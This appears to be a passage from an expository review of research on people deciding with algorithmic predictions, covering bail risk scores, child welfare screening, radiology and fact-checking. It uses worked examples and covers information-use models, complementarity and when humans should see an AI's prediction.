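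One common solution is to assume that the detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score. In the example, 20% of them (8 people) would have fled. But the judge may have detained them for a good reason, such as a defendant's remark to the police about leaving the state. The assumption rules out the possibility that the judge has useful private information, which is what the researchers are trying to detect.

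*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that part of the problem disappears if researchers randomly choose which cases get a recommendation. In an invented example, judges decide 100 cases without a recommendation and 100 similar cases with one. An unknown number $N$ of people in each group would commit no crime if released.

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
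|---|---|---|
| Released, committed a crime | 12 | 15 |
| Released, committed no crime | 48 | 55 |
| Detained, would have committed no crime | $N - 48$ | $N - 55$ |
| Total errors (first row plus third) | $N - 36$ | $N - 40$ |

Random assignment makes $N$ about the same in both groups, so the recommendation prevents four errors per 100 cases whatever $N$ is. We still don't know how many errors the judges made in total. The data put limits on how well the algorithm would have done alone, but don't give an exact figure.

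### When the score is wrong

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving its child welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports they received. The staff decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending someone to investigate. They know what the caller said and can look up hundreds of items of administrative data about the family. They needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a report if the score for the predicted risk of a child being placed outside the home was 18 or higher.

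A technical fault then made some scores wrong, mainly because database queries returned zeros for information that was on file. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores staff should have seen and used the fault to test whether staff followed the scores blindly. If so, staff would have investigated the same share of reports showing a score of, say, 11 to 15, whether or not the score was correct.

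The same patterns did not appear in these decisions. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of the reports that required a supervisor's approval to screen out, but only 57% of those where this requirement was a mistake.

Staff did take the scores into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the county introduced the tool, but they chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score called for a supervisor's approval, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

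The staff could have produced this pattern without noticing that a score was wrong. They could still see the records that the fault had turned into zeros, so they had information the algorithm lacked. Reading a family's history and giving it the usual weight would have been enough. This is good evidence that people can make up for inputs an algorithm has lost, but weaker evidence that they can do the harder task of telling when a correctly calculated prediction is misleading.

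Staff were also better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They were less likely to investigate a report with too high a score only when that score was in the highest range. A follow-up paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found a slight automation bias in cases where staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen a report out. Staff may have trusted the score too much, or been reluctant to ask the supervisor.

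The reports that staff investigated despite a score that was too low seem to have been serious. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. But these figures reflect the county's own judgement about families it chose to investigate, so selective labels remain a problem.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that senior staff at this hotline investigated more reports than junior and temporary staff, even when the reports had the same characteristics and scores. Senior staff may have had better judgement or been more cautious.

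### A trial that measured harm to children

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a later randomised trial in another county, with a sample of 4,681. The trial avoided the selective labels problem by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Teams of social workers were given access to a risk score for a random selection of reported families. The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Teams could choose whether to look at it, and did so in at least 73% of decisions.

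Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. Yet these teams didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. They investigated more of the children at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health. If researchers had measured only how far people moved towards the prediction, they would have concluded that the score had almost no effect.

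Notes from the teams' discussions suggest an explanation. When teams had the score, they seem to have paid more attention to things it didn't cover, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed there. The score was based on the family's history, so it may have saved them from piecing that history together. The gains were concentrated in complex cases.

The algorithm predicted how much danger a child was in, but a team with limited staff needs to know whether a visit would make the child safer. A family with a long and unchanging history may have a high score but gain little from another investigation. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the algorithm did not decide any cases alone in the trial.

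### How often do judges override?

Many American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release someone before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm recommends release or detention. Two randomised trials tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. The score comes with a recommendation, which researchers reduced to a choice between release without payment and stricter conditions such as cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed the one in Utah.

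| Court | Judges disagreed with a recommendation they couldn't see | Judges disagreed with a recommendation they could see | Judges were usually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | not measured | 18% | neither stricter nor more lenient |
| Dane County | 30.1% | 24.5% | more lenient |
| Utah, four counties | 57.7% | 51.7% | stricter |

In both trials, seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement slightly, by about six percentage points. In Utah, when the algorithm recommended release, judges required cash bail in about 80% of cases if they couldn't see the recommendation and 72% if they could.

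Overrides in Dane County, Wisconsin, and Utah went in opposite directions, which is one reason not to assume that judges override an algorithm because they think it is inaccurate. A judge in Utah and a judge in Wisconsin could both accept the algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk but disagree about how much risk justifies cash bail.

### Did the scores improve outcomes?

The same patterns did not appear in Dane County. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the pretrial risk score changed some decisions. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, the share released without payment fell from 58% to 45% when officials could see the score. But seeing the score did not significantly change the share of defendants who committed a new crime (28% with the score and 27% without), the number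 of missed court dates or the time people spent in jail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about accuracy from 1,891 of the cases. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and following them every time would have made the decisions worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would not have committed a crime without it. Grimon and Mills point out that these interim data come from a single judge.

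Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations for this result besides officials making poor use of a useful prediction. The score may not have been very informative, since people with high and low scores missed court dates at surprisingly similar rates. Bail also seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even perfect use of a perfect prediction could have prevented little crime, and we can learn little from the trial about how well officials used the score.

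*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia changed their sentences in response to risk scores, but with no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the study reported that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. If judges had gradually come to let the algorithm decide for them, we would expect them to use the scores more over time.

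### How many judges beat the algorithm?

Angelova and colleagues could study judges' skill more directly because bail judges in their city have a narrow legal duty. The judges must release most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new arrests, and they may consider only factors related to those risks. The data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

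Some judges may override the algorithm only because they want to release more or fewer people. To rule this out, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, they compare those 70 with the 70 who have the lowest predicted risk. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but is stricter than its designers would release the same 70 people and get the same result, so any difference must come from ranking defendants differently.

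The judge will have detained some of those 70, so their outcomes are missing. Angelova and colleagues estimate them by comparing judges, since the court assigns cases more or less at random. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 15%. Extending that trend to a 100% release rate gives about 16%, which is the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone below that score.

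On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by overriding the algorithm at random.

All of these judges could see the algorithm's recommendations, so 90% of them fell short of complementarity. The study doesn't show whether the recommendations helped them, because it had no comparison group of judges without the algorithm. The 10% figure is an estimate of how many judges are skilled, and the estimates for individual judges are too noisy for a court to tell reliably whose overrides it should trust.

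### Private information, noise or a different goal?

Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining a man and the judge releases him. The court record would look the same whether the judge knew that the man had just started treatment for an addiction, was in a good mood because the local football team had won, or agreed that the man was risky but thought jail would do more harm than good.

Angelova and colleagues separated private information from noise by building a model that predicts judges' release decisions from the same information the algorithm uses. The model copies how the judges usually weigh that information but leaves out everything else that influences them. If the judges do better than the model, those other influences must include useful private information, and if they do worse, the influences are mostly noise.

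The judges who beat the algorithm also beat their imitation, while the other judges did worse than theirs. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting a judge's overrides would not show how good the judge was.

The less skilled judges had private information but used it badly. They gave too much weight to whether a defendant lived in another state, which predicts little, and too little weight to aggravating factors noted in the file, such as a threat to a victim. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Participants in the demand experiments similarly departed too far from the algorithm when their private information was worth little.

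When the law allows judges to pursue several goals, it is harder to identify which ones influenced a decision. A judge's sentence may reflect punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime, so researchers can't infer from the sentence alone what the judge predicted. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, calls this the "omitted payoff" problem.

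In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggested they had other goals. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, a defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than the recommendation, while Black defendants received longer ones. A judge might spare someone with a job because prison would leave a family without an income, even if the risk score is right. The longer sentences for Black defendants have no such justification and may reflect bias. Systematic departures can't all be noise, but they can come from consistent mistakes as well as legitimate goals.

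Whether a score helped may depend on whose goals we use to judge it. In Utah, Imai and colleagues compared decisions made with and without the score under many assumptions about how much harm crime and cash bail do. The score had made judges more lenient, so decisions made with it tended to do better when the researchers assumed that cash bail was harmful. Someone less worried about the harm of cash bail could reach a less favourable conclusion from the same data.

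### Following a recommendation for protection

People can also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for judges, who can partly blame the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime.

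Elections have a similar effect in the other direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. The recommendations were no more informative before an election, so the judges were probably responding to public scrutiny.

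A judge's decision reflects both a belief about the defendant and the consequences for the judge, so a judge can move towards a recommendation without finding it any more convincing. This makes judges' decisions harder to compare with the age experiment, where the bonus depended only on accuracy.

### College advisers

Advisers at Georgia State University could make more use of what they knew, because the algorithm only flagged students at risk and the advisers decided how to respond. The university took part in a randomised trial of a programme that combined these alerts with more intensive advising. Students in the programme had a graduation rate 7% higher after six years, but none of the other ten institutions in the trial found a significant benefit. Because all eleven tested the same programme, the alerts alone probably don't explain Georgia State's success.

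Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for signs that advisers used information that an algorithm lacked. Five advisers had recorded 5,269 meetings and chosen from a list of 20 actions, such as sending a student to career counselling. The test resembles the one for emergency-room doctors but concerns actions instead of predictions. It checks, for example, whether receiving career counselling predicts who stays enrolled or gets better grades among students whose records would look alike to an algorithm.

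Finding such a relationship doesn't prove that advisers are good at choosing who needs counselling, although we would expect one if they were. If counselling works, students who receive it will do better than similar students even if advisers pick them by lottery. Schechtman and colleagues prove that no amount of data of this kind can show whether advisers choose well.

Five of the 20 actions passed the test, and Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two in three of the actions advisers took were plausibly well targeted in this sense. The advisers' written comments make this more believable, because they mention students' money problems, personal circumstances and career plans, much of which wouldn't be in a university database. However, the researchers didn't have the algorithm's past predictions, so they couldn't check what advisers did when their judgement differed from the algorithm's.

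### Managers and planners

Overrides are easier to study in companies than in courts because profit is easier to measure than justice. In a 2020 field experiment, Kesavan and Kushwaha let merchants in the automotive industry override an automated system. The overrides reduced profit overall but increased it for some products. A company that looked only at total profit might stop all overrides, including those that increased profit.

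Fogliato and colleagues review other business studies, which suggest that when companies sell to other companies, human judgement can increase profit on unusual or complex orders, where a salesperson may know something the pricing algorithm doesn't. But in a hiring study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which Angelova and colleagues cite, managers who often overrode the algorithm ended up with worse employees.

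In a 2010 study of supermarket ordering, van Donselaar and colleagues found that store managers who changed an automated system's orders took account of the cost of handling goods in the shop, which the system ignored. For example, a manager might order early so that staff don't have to unpack two large deliveries on the same day. That order would look like a mistake if we scored it only by how closely it matched demand.

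## What do performance scores and models of information use each miss?

Researchers need little more than a definition of a good decision to score how well people decide with an AI. A hospital can use the score to judge whether the AI helped, but only for the version, people and cases in the study, so it needs a new study when the developer releases a new version.

Models of how people use information can reveal more than performance scores. Agarwal and colleagues used theirs to explain why the AI hadn't made radiologists more accurate on average, and to calculate the effects of policies that no hospital had tried. But such results are only as reliable as the assumed ideal reasoner, the reported beliefs and the equation for how beliefs change.

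### One score, three explanations

Suppose three hospitals each test an AI on 100 patients. At every hospital, the doctor alone, the AI alone, and the doctor with the AI are each right for 70 of the patients.

In two of the hospitals, the doctor and the AI give the same answer for 60 patients, and that answer is correct for 50 of them. Their answers differ for the other 40 patients, and each is correct for 20. The AI also marks each answer as high or low confidence. In the disagreements, 15 of its 20 high-confidence answers are correct, compared with 5 of its 20 low-confidence answers. A doctor who followed the AI only when its confidence was high would be correct for 30 of these 40 patients, and for 80 patients overall. Instead, one doctor always ignores the AI and the other always adopts its answer. In the remaining hospital, the AI gives the same answer as the doctor for every patient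 and adds no information.

| | Doctor ignores the AI | Doctor copies the AI | AI repeats what the doctor knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| AI alone | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Doctor with the AI | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Errors the AI helped to correct | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| New errors after seeing the AI | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Best use of both | 80 | 80 | 70 |

Doctors who ignore the AI need a reason to consider its predictions, while those who copy it need to learn when to trust them. If the AI's predictions add nothing to what a doctor already knows, training would waste money.

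If the hospitals recorded each doctor's first and final answers, the counts that Campagner and colleagues use would show who copied the AI and who ignored it. But those counts are based on which answers turned out to be right. By that standard, a perfect doctor in the first two hospitals would pick the right answer in all 40 disagreements and be right about 90 patients, which nobody could have done with the information they had. The fair target is 80 patients, and finding it requires a model of how well a doctor could do with that information.

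### How much information did people leave unused?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, developed a way to estimate that target. Let $R(V)$ be the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees only the information $V$ and knows how it relates to the outcome. If $D$ stands for the decisions a person made, the value that $V$ could add to them is

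$$R(D, V) - R(D)$$

The ideal decision-maker treats the person's decisions as one more clue, because any information the person used should show up in those decisions.

Guo and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without one, 50 for carrying one on a dry day, and none otherwise, so carrying an umbrella is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above one in three. The invented figures below compare what a person would have done alone with a weather app's forecast over 100 days.

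| Person's own choice | App's forecast | Rainy days | Dry days | Best choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Rain | 20 | 5 | Umbrella | 250 |
| Umbrella | Dry | 8 | 12 | Umbrella | 600 |
| No umbrella | Rain | 8 | 12 | Umbrella | 600 |
| No umbrella | Dry | 4 | 31 | No umbrella | 400 |

The best use of both the app and the person's own choices loses 1,850 points. The person's choices alone lose 2,050, so the app could save 200 points. The same app would save 950 points for someone with no information, who would otherwise carry an umbrella every day and lose 3,000. The app saves the first person less because their choices already reflect most of its information.

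An accuracy score would not show this gain. The person's own choices match the weather on 71 days, while the best choices match it on only 67, because it is worth carrying an umbrella on many days that turn out dry.

We apply the same formula to a person's final decisions to see how much value they left unused. If they ignored the app, its forecasts could still add 200 points. If they took an umbrella whenever they or the app favoured it, the forecasts could add nothing more.

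A person can score zero on this measure and still decide badly. Someone who chose the opposite of the best option every day would leave no information unused, because an ideal decision-maker could simply reverse their choices. We still need their actual payoff to see how badly they chose.

Valuing pieces of information one at a time can also mislead. For example, seeing one of two fair coin flips doesn't help you predict whether they match, even though seeing both gives you the answer. Guo and colleagues suggest averaging how much each piece adds to every possible combination of the others.

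### Does more new information lead to better decisions?

Guo and colleagues tested the measure in a preregistered experiment with 421 people in the United States. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. They saw six facts about each house, but two were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and shown on altered scales that made them hard to interpret. One of the two AIs used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand.

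The researchers added noise to the first AI's data to make the two AIs about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. By their measure, the six-fact AI could reduce the error of someone who already made ideal use of people's guesses by 4.6 percentage points, while the four-fact AI could reduce it by only 2.0.

They also varied the explanation. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also saw how much each fact had raised or lowered it. For a third group, the display also highlighted the facts through which the AI added most to what people already knew. The researchers had estimated this from other people's guesses. The table shows how much each version reduced participants' average error, in percentage points.

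| | Prediction only | With each fact's effect | With new information highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with six facts | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI with four facts | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

Across all the displays, the AI with more to add reduced error by 6.24 points and the other by 5.96, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.555). Without an explanation, the AI with less to add did slightly better. The AI with more to add was clearly ahead only when the display highlighted what was new. That result may be less certain than it looks, because the tests appear to treat each participant's 12 answers as independent.

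Participants improved by more than the measure of new information allows for an ideal user. This can happen because the measure starts from the best use of people's first guesses, while real people often misjudge prices in ways that an ideal user would correct. An AI can help them correct these errors even if it has no new information. For example, a beginner who reads X-rays badly could learn a lot from an AI that reads the same image well. A performance score includes this benefit, which the measure of new information leaves out.

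The measure also had mixed success in data that Vodrahalli and colleagues collected on four other tasks. The AI had the most to add on questions about art, and people improved most there. But although it had more to add on questions about census data than on those about cities (0.115 versus 0.092 in squared error), people improved less than half as much on the census questions (0.014 versus 0.034).

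A model of information use is more useful than a performance score for finding out what people did with a prediction. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the recorded information, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. After people had seen the predictions, their judgements contained only about 30%. Most features of the videos could have improved these final judgements about as much as their initial judgements, so people seem to have moved towards the AI's predictions without using them to look at the videos more carefully. The percentages depend on what the researchers recorded, which was seven features of each video, the judgements and the predictions.

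They also applied the measure to chest X-rays, taking the correct answers from blood tests for heart problems instead of other radiologists' opinions. Five AI models and the radiologists' written reports each contained information that the other lacked. But the researchers reduced every report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", so some of what the AI appeared to add may have been in the full reports.

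In practice, the ideal decision-maker is a statistical model that researchers fit to data. With three kinds of model, the estimated value of the same X-ray information was 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108, the largest over 40% higher than the smallest. Doctors may also disagree about how bad a missed diagnosis is, so Guo and colleagues recalculate the value under many different assumptions about this. One of their five AI models was the most informative under all of them, so a hospital could choose it without settling the disagreement.

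### Can a person separate cases that look identical to an algorithm?

We can test whether doctors have private information without estimating how an ideal reasoner would use it. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) start with pairs of patients whose recorded data are the same or nearly the same. Suppose a doctor admits one patient to hospital and sends the other home, and only the admitted patient later comes to harm. Both decisions were right, and swapping them would make both wrong. If the doctor had used only the recorded data, the decisions would have been just as likely to be reversed.

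The researchers flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the decisions, score the result, and repeat this many times. If the real decisions score better than almost all the shuffled ones, the doctor must have used something else. For example, suppose the decisions and the outcomes both differ in ten pairs, and the doctor got nine of them the right way round. Coin flips would do at least that well only about 1% of the time (11 in 1,024).

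Exact matches are rare, so the test usually relies on close ones. Using more pairs makes it easier to detect private information, but the extra pairs match less well, and a doctor might be responding to the recorded differences within those pairs.

A doctor can pass this test and still be less accurate than the algorithm. For example, an outcome might depend equally on two numbers, only one of which is in the records. The algorithm uses the recorded number precisely. The doctor sees both numbers but notices only whether each is high or low. The doctor's estimates may be less accurate overall, but they contain information about the unrecorded number that no algorithm could get from the records.

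Alur and colleagues found this pattern among emergency-room patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The test gave strong evidence that doctors used information beyond the nine inputs to the hospital's risk score. Comparing small groups of identical patients had provided only weak evidence of this, but the test pools the evidence from every pair.

In their later analysis of such patients, Alur and colleagues report that doctors' decisions to admit or discharge were right 55% of the time, while admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. But the doctors admitted 99% of the patients who needed hospital care, and that rule would have admitted only 73%. The doctors were accepting many unnecessary admissions to avoid a few dangerous discharges, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well they did.

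### Finding the groups where judgement helps

The swapping test shows that doctors know something extra, but not which patients it helps. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore sort cases into groups within which algorithms can no longer tell who has the condition. They first choose a class of algorithms, such as all short decision trees. A group $S$ is indistinguishable to that class if, for every algorithm $f$ in it,

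$$|\operatorname{Cov}(f(X),\, Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha$$

Here $X$ is the recorded data, $Y$ is the outcome and $\alpha$ is a small number. Within the group, the algorithms' predictions have almost no relationship with the outcome. If a person's judgement is still related to the outcome there, it can improve on all of the algorithms' predictions.

Suppose such a group contains 100 patients, of whom 50 come to harm. The best an algorithm can do is give everyone a probability of 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. A doctor admits 50 of the patients, and 35 of them come to harm, compared with 15 of the other 50. Predicting 0.7 for the admitted patients and 0.3 for the rest lowers the error to 0.21. In general, using a person's judgement this way lowers squared error by at least four times the square of the judgement's covariance with the outcome, apart from a small allowance for $\alpha$.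 Here the covariance is 0.10, which gives the reduction of 0.04.

Alur and colleagues applied the method to 500 chest X-rays, comparing how well three radiologists and eight leading algorithms detected atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. They used the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the correct answer. Overall, the three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But in a group of 148 patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms classified every patient as having atelectasis, while the radiologists correctly ruled it out in 19% to 48% of those who did not have it.

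This shows that the radiologists saw something in the images that the algorithms' verdicts didn't reflect, but not that they made fewer mistakes. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the algorithms, which answered "yes" for every patient, were right about 106. The three radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107. They corrected some false alarms but missed some real cases. The paper ranks them above the algorithms because it uses a correlation measure that gives zero to anyone who answers "yes" every time. If both kinds of error matter equally, a hospital would gain almost nothing by asking one of these radiologists to decide the 148 cases.

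The emergency-room results also show that having more information may not improve a score much. Alur and colleagues sorted patients into seven groups that short decision trees couldn't separate further. Doctors' decisions still helped predict who would come to harm. But adding those decisions to the predictions for 724 new patients lowered squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not significant.

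Doctors' judgement was most useful in one of the seven groups. Consulting them only about that group would automate 86% of decisions. This policy would admit 54% of the patients who didn't need hospital care, compared with 77% under the doctors' decisions. It would admit 97.4% of those who did need it, below the 99% expected under medical guidelines.

All these results depend on which algorithms the researchers considered. A better algorithm might distinguish between patients whom short decision trees group together, and the doctor's advantage could then disappear. The tests also show only whether a person has something to add, not what the person would do after seeing the algorithm's prediction.

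### New information minus the cost of misuse

Amin and colleagues connect the value of an AI's information to what people do with it. For squared error and some similar measures, they prove that

$$L_{\text{person}} - L_{\text{team}} = \text{value of the AI's new information} - \text{penalty for misuse}$$

where $L$ is average error. The value is how much an ideal user would gain from seeing the prediction. With squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the ideal user's estimate and the one the person actually gives. The same bookkeeping works for the three hospitals. Where the doctor ignores or copies the AI, its information is worth 10 correct answers and misuse costs 10. Where the AI repeats what the doctor knows, both are zero. "Person" here means someone who makes perfect use of their own information, so the equation also leaves out the help that an AI can give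 to a beginner.

To work out when misuse outweighs new information, Amin and colleagues assume a person who knows how reliable both they and the AI are, and whose only mistake is to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. This mistake, called signal dependence neglect, best explained the radiologists' reports.

The model measures the strength of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let $\tau_0$ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, $\tau_H$ that of the person's evidence and $\tau_A$ that of the AI's. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. With $T = \tau_0 + \tau_H + \tau_A$, the average squared errors are

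$$L_{\text{person}} = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_H} \qquad L_{\text{AI}} = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_A} \qquad L_{\text{team}} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

If there is no overlap, the last term is zero and the person makes no mistake. The table assumes an overlap of 0.6 and sets both $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ to 1, so the person alone has an error of 0.5.

| Strength of the AI ($\tau_A$) | Value of new information | Penalty for misuse | Person with the AI | AI alone |
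|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0085 | 0.0126 | 0.5041 | 0.8333 |
| 1.0 | 0.0556 | 0.0222 | 0.4667 | 0.5000 |
| 1.5 | 0.1034 | 0.0361 | 0.4327 | 0.4000 |

The weak AI makes the person perform slightly worse, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. An AI as strong as the person produces complementarity, meaning the two together do better than either alone. With the strongest AI, the person does better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone. Counting shared evidence twice does more harm as the AI improves, because the person gives more weight to its predictions and so double-counts more of that evidence.

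More generally, the AI improves the person's decisions (augmentation) when

$$\tau_A > (\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$$

If the overlap is below one half, the right-hand side is negative and any AI helps, because more of its evidence is new to the person than repeated. Above one half, the AI has to be strong enough for its new evidence to outweigh the double counting. Complementarity is possible only if

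$$\lambda < \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0+\tau_H)}$$

When $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are again 1, this limit is 0.75. The next table shows who should decide at three levels of overlap, depending on how strong the AI is.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with the AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | never | below 2.56 | above 2.56 |
| 0.60 | below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | above 1.21 |
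| 0.80 | below 1 | never | above 1 |

None of this would happen to someone who allowed for overlap correctly. A better AI would always help them, and they would never do worse with it than it does alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that if people don't learn to use AI better, leaving them out of decisions eventually becomes the best option. This assumes that the AI can keep improving for long enough. In their model, the AI draws only on evidence it can access, such as medical records, and that evidence may run out. At an overlap of 0.25, the AI has to be 2.56 times as strong as the person before it does better alone. If all the evidence it can access is only twice as strong as the person's, it will never do better alone.

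The cutoff of one half depends on people giving the AI its full weight. If we put the radiologists' estimated weight of 0.26 into the model instead, a weak AI helps whenever the overlap is below about 0.87. So to use the published cutoff, a hospital would need to know how much weight its doctors give to predictions. It would also need to know the overlap, which Amin and colleagues don't measure because their paper is purely theoretical.

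### Predicting the effect of a different AI

A hospital that has tested one AI will soon have to decide about the next version. Performance studies of other systems give it little guidance, because most of the variation between experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis remains unexplained. A model of how people use information can give a prediction for the new version, but the prediction depends on which model the hospital uses.

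Suppose someone is 80% sure that a person in a photograph is over 21, then sees an AI's recommendation of "More likely Over 21". A new version of the AI doubles the strength of this evidence from 2:1 to 4:1. Under Bayes' rule, their final belief would be 94% instead of 89%. Under inertial updating, they would stay at 80% with either version because they already agree with the recommendation. In the age experiment, a flexible version of each approach predicted some participants best, so a hospital would have little reason to rely on just one of them.

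Predictions also depend on whether people report what they really believe. Correcting for radiologists' exaggerated probabilities more than doubled the estimated weight they gave the AI's evidence. A hospital planning a training course might draw different lessons from the corrected and uncorrected estimates, even though both come from the same X-ray readings.

These models miss some benefits. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the risk score seems to have helped social workers by freeing them to look at what the score left out. The equations above assume that a person's own evidence stays the same when a prediction appears, so they can't represent someone who responds by looking for more. The researchers could detect the benefit without knowing in advance how the score would help, because they counted injuries.

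## When should a person see the prediction, and in what form?

A hospital or newspaper can choose a policy without knowing why people misuse predictions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) show in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that it can be enough to measure how often people decide correctly after seeing each possible prediction.

### The accuracy curve

Suppose an AI estimates the probability $x$ that a statement is true, and a person sees $x$ before labelling the statement true or false. Agarwal and colleagues define $V(x)$ as the chance that the person's label is correct.

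If the AI is calibrated, someone who sees 0.8 and always answers "true" will be right 80% of the time. Someone who sees 0.2 and always answers "false" will also be right 80% of the time. Following the AI therefore gives an accuracy equal to the larger of $x$ and $1-x$. If people who see 0.8 are right only 75% of the time, they would do better to copy the AI, so the designer should let the AI decide those cases. If people who see 0.5 are right 62% of the time, they know something useful and should decide. The best accuracy available at each probability is

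$$W(x) = \max\{V(x),\; x,\; 1-x\}$$

The designer can also use the curve to decide whether to hide detail. Suppose the AI's probability is 0.5 for one statement and 0.9 for another. The designer can show each number, or group the two statements and show only their average probability, 0.7. Showing each number is better if the average of $V(0.5)$ and $V(0.9)$ is higher than $V(0.7)$. If the same is true of every such pair, the curve is convex (it bends upwards), and people should see the exact probability in every case they decide.

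The curve may not be convex if people make less effort when the AI is confident. Someone who sees 0.9 may not look for evidence they would have found after seeing 0.7, so a vaguer prediction could lead to better decisions.

Overconfidence, laziness and double counting all change the curve, but the designer doesn't need to tell them apart if people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on its wording or the mix of cases behind it. For example, people who see 0.7 would have to do equally well whether the AI's own estimate was 0.7 every time, or 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half.

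This assumption can fail when the person and the AI share evidence. In the extreme case, they have exactly the same evidence. When that evidence points neither way, the AI gives 0.5 and the person can only guess. But if the designer groups statements that the evidence proves true with an equal number that it proves false, and reports 0.5 for all of them, the person will see the same number and get every statement right.

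### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on online participants, who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% were true. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in 2024. It had no internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities. Participants could search the web and learned the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct verdict, and their chance of winning $20 rose with the accuracy of their own probabilities.

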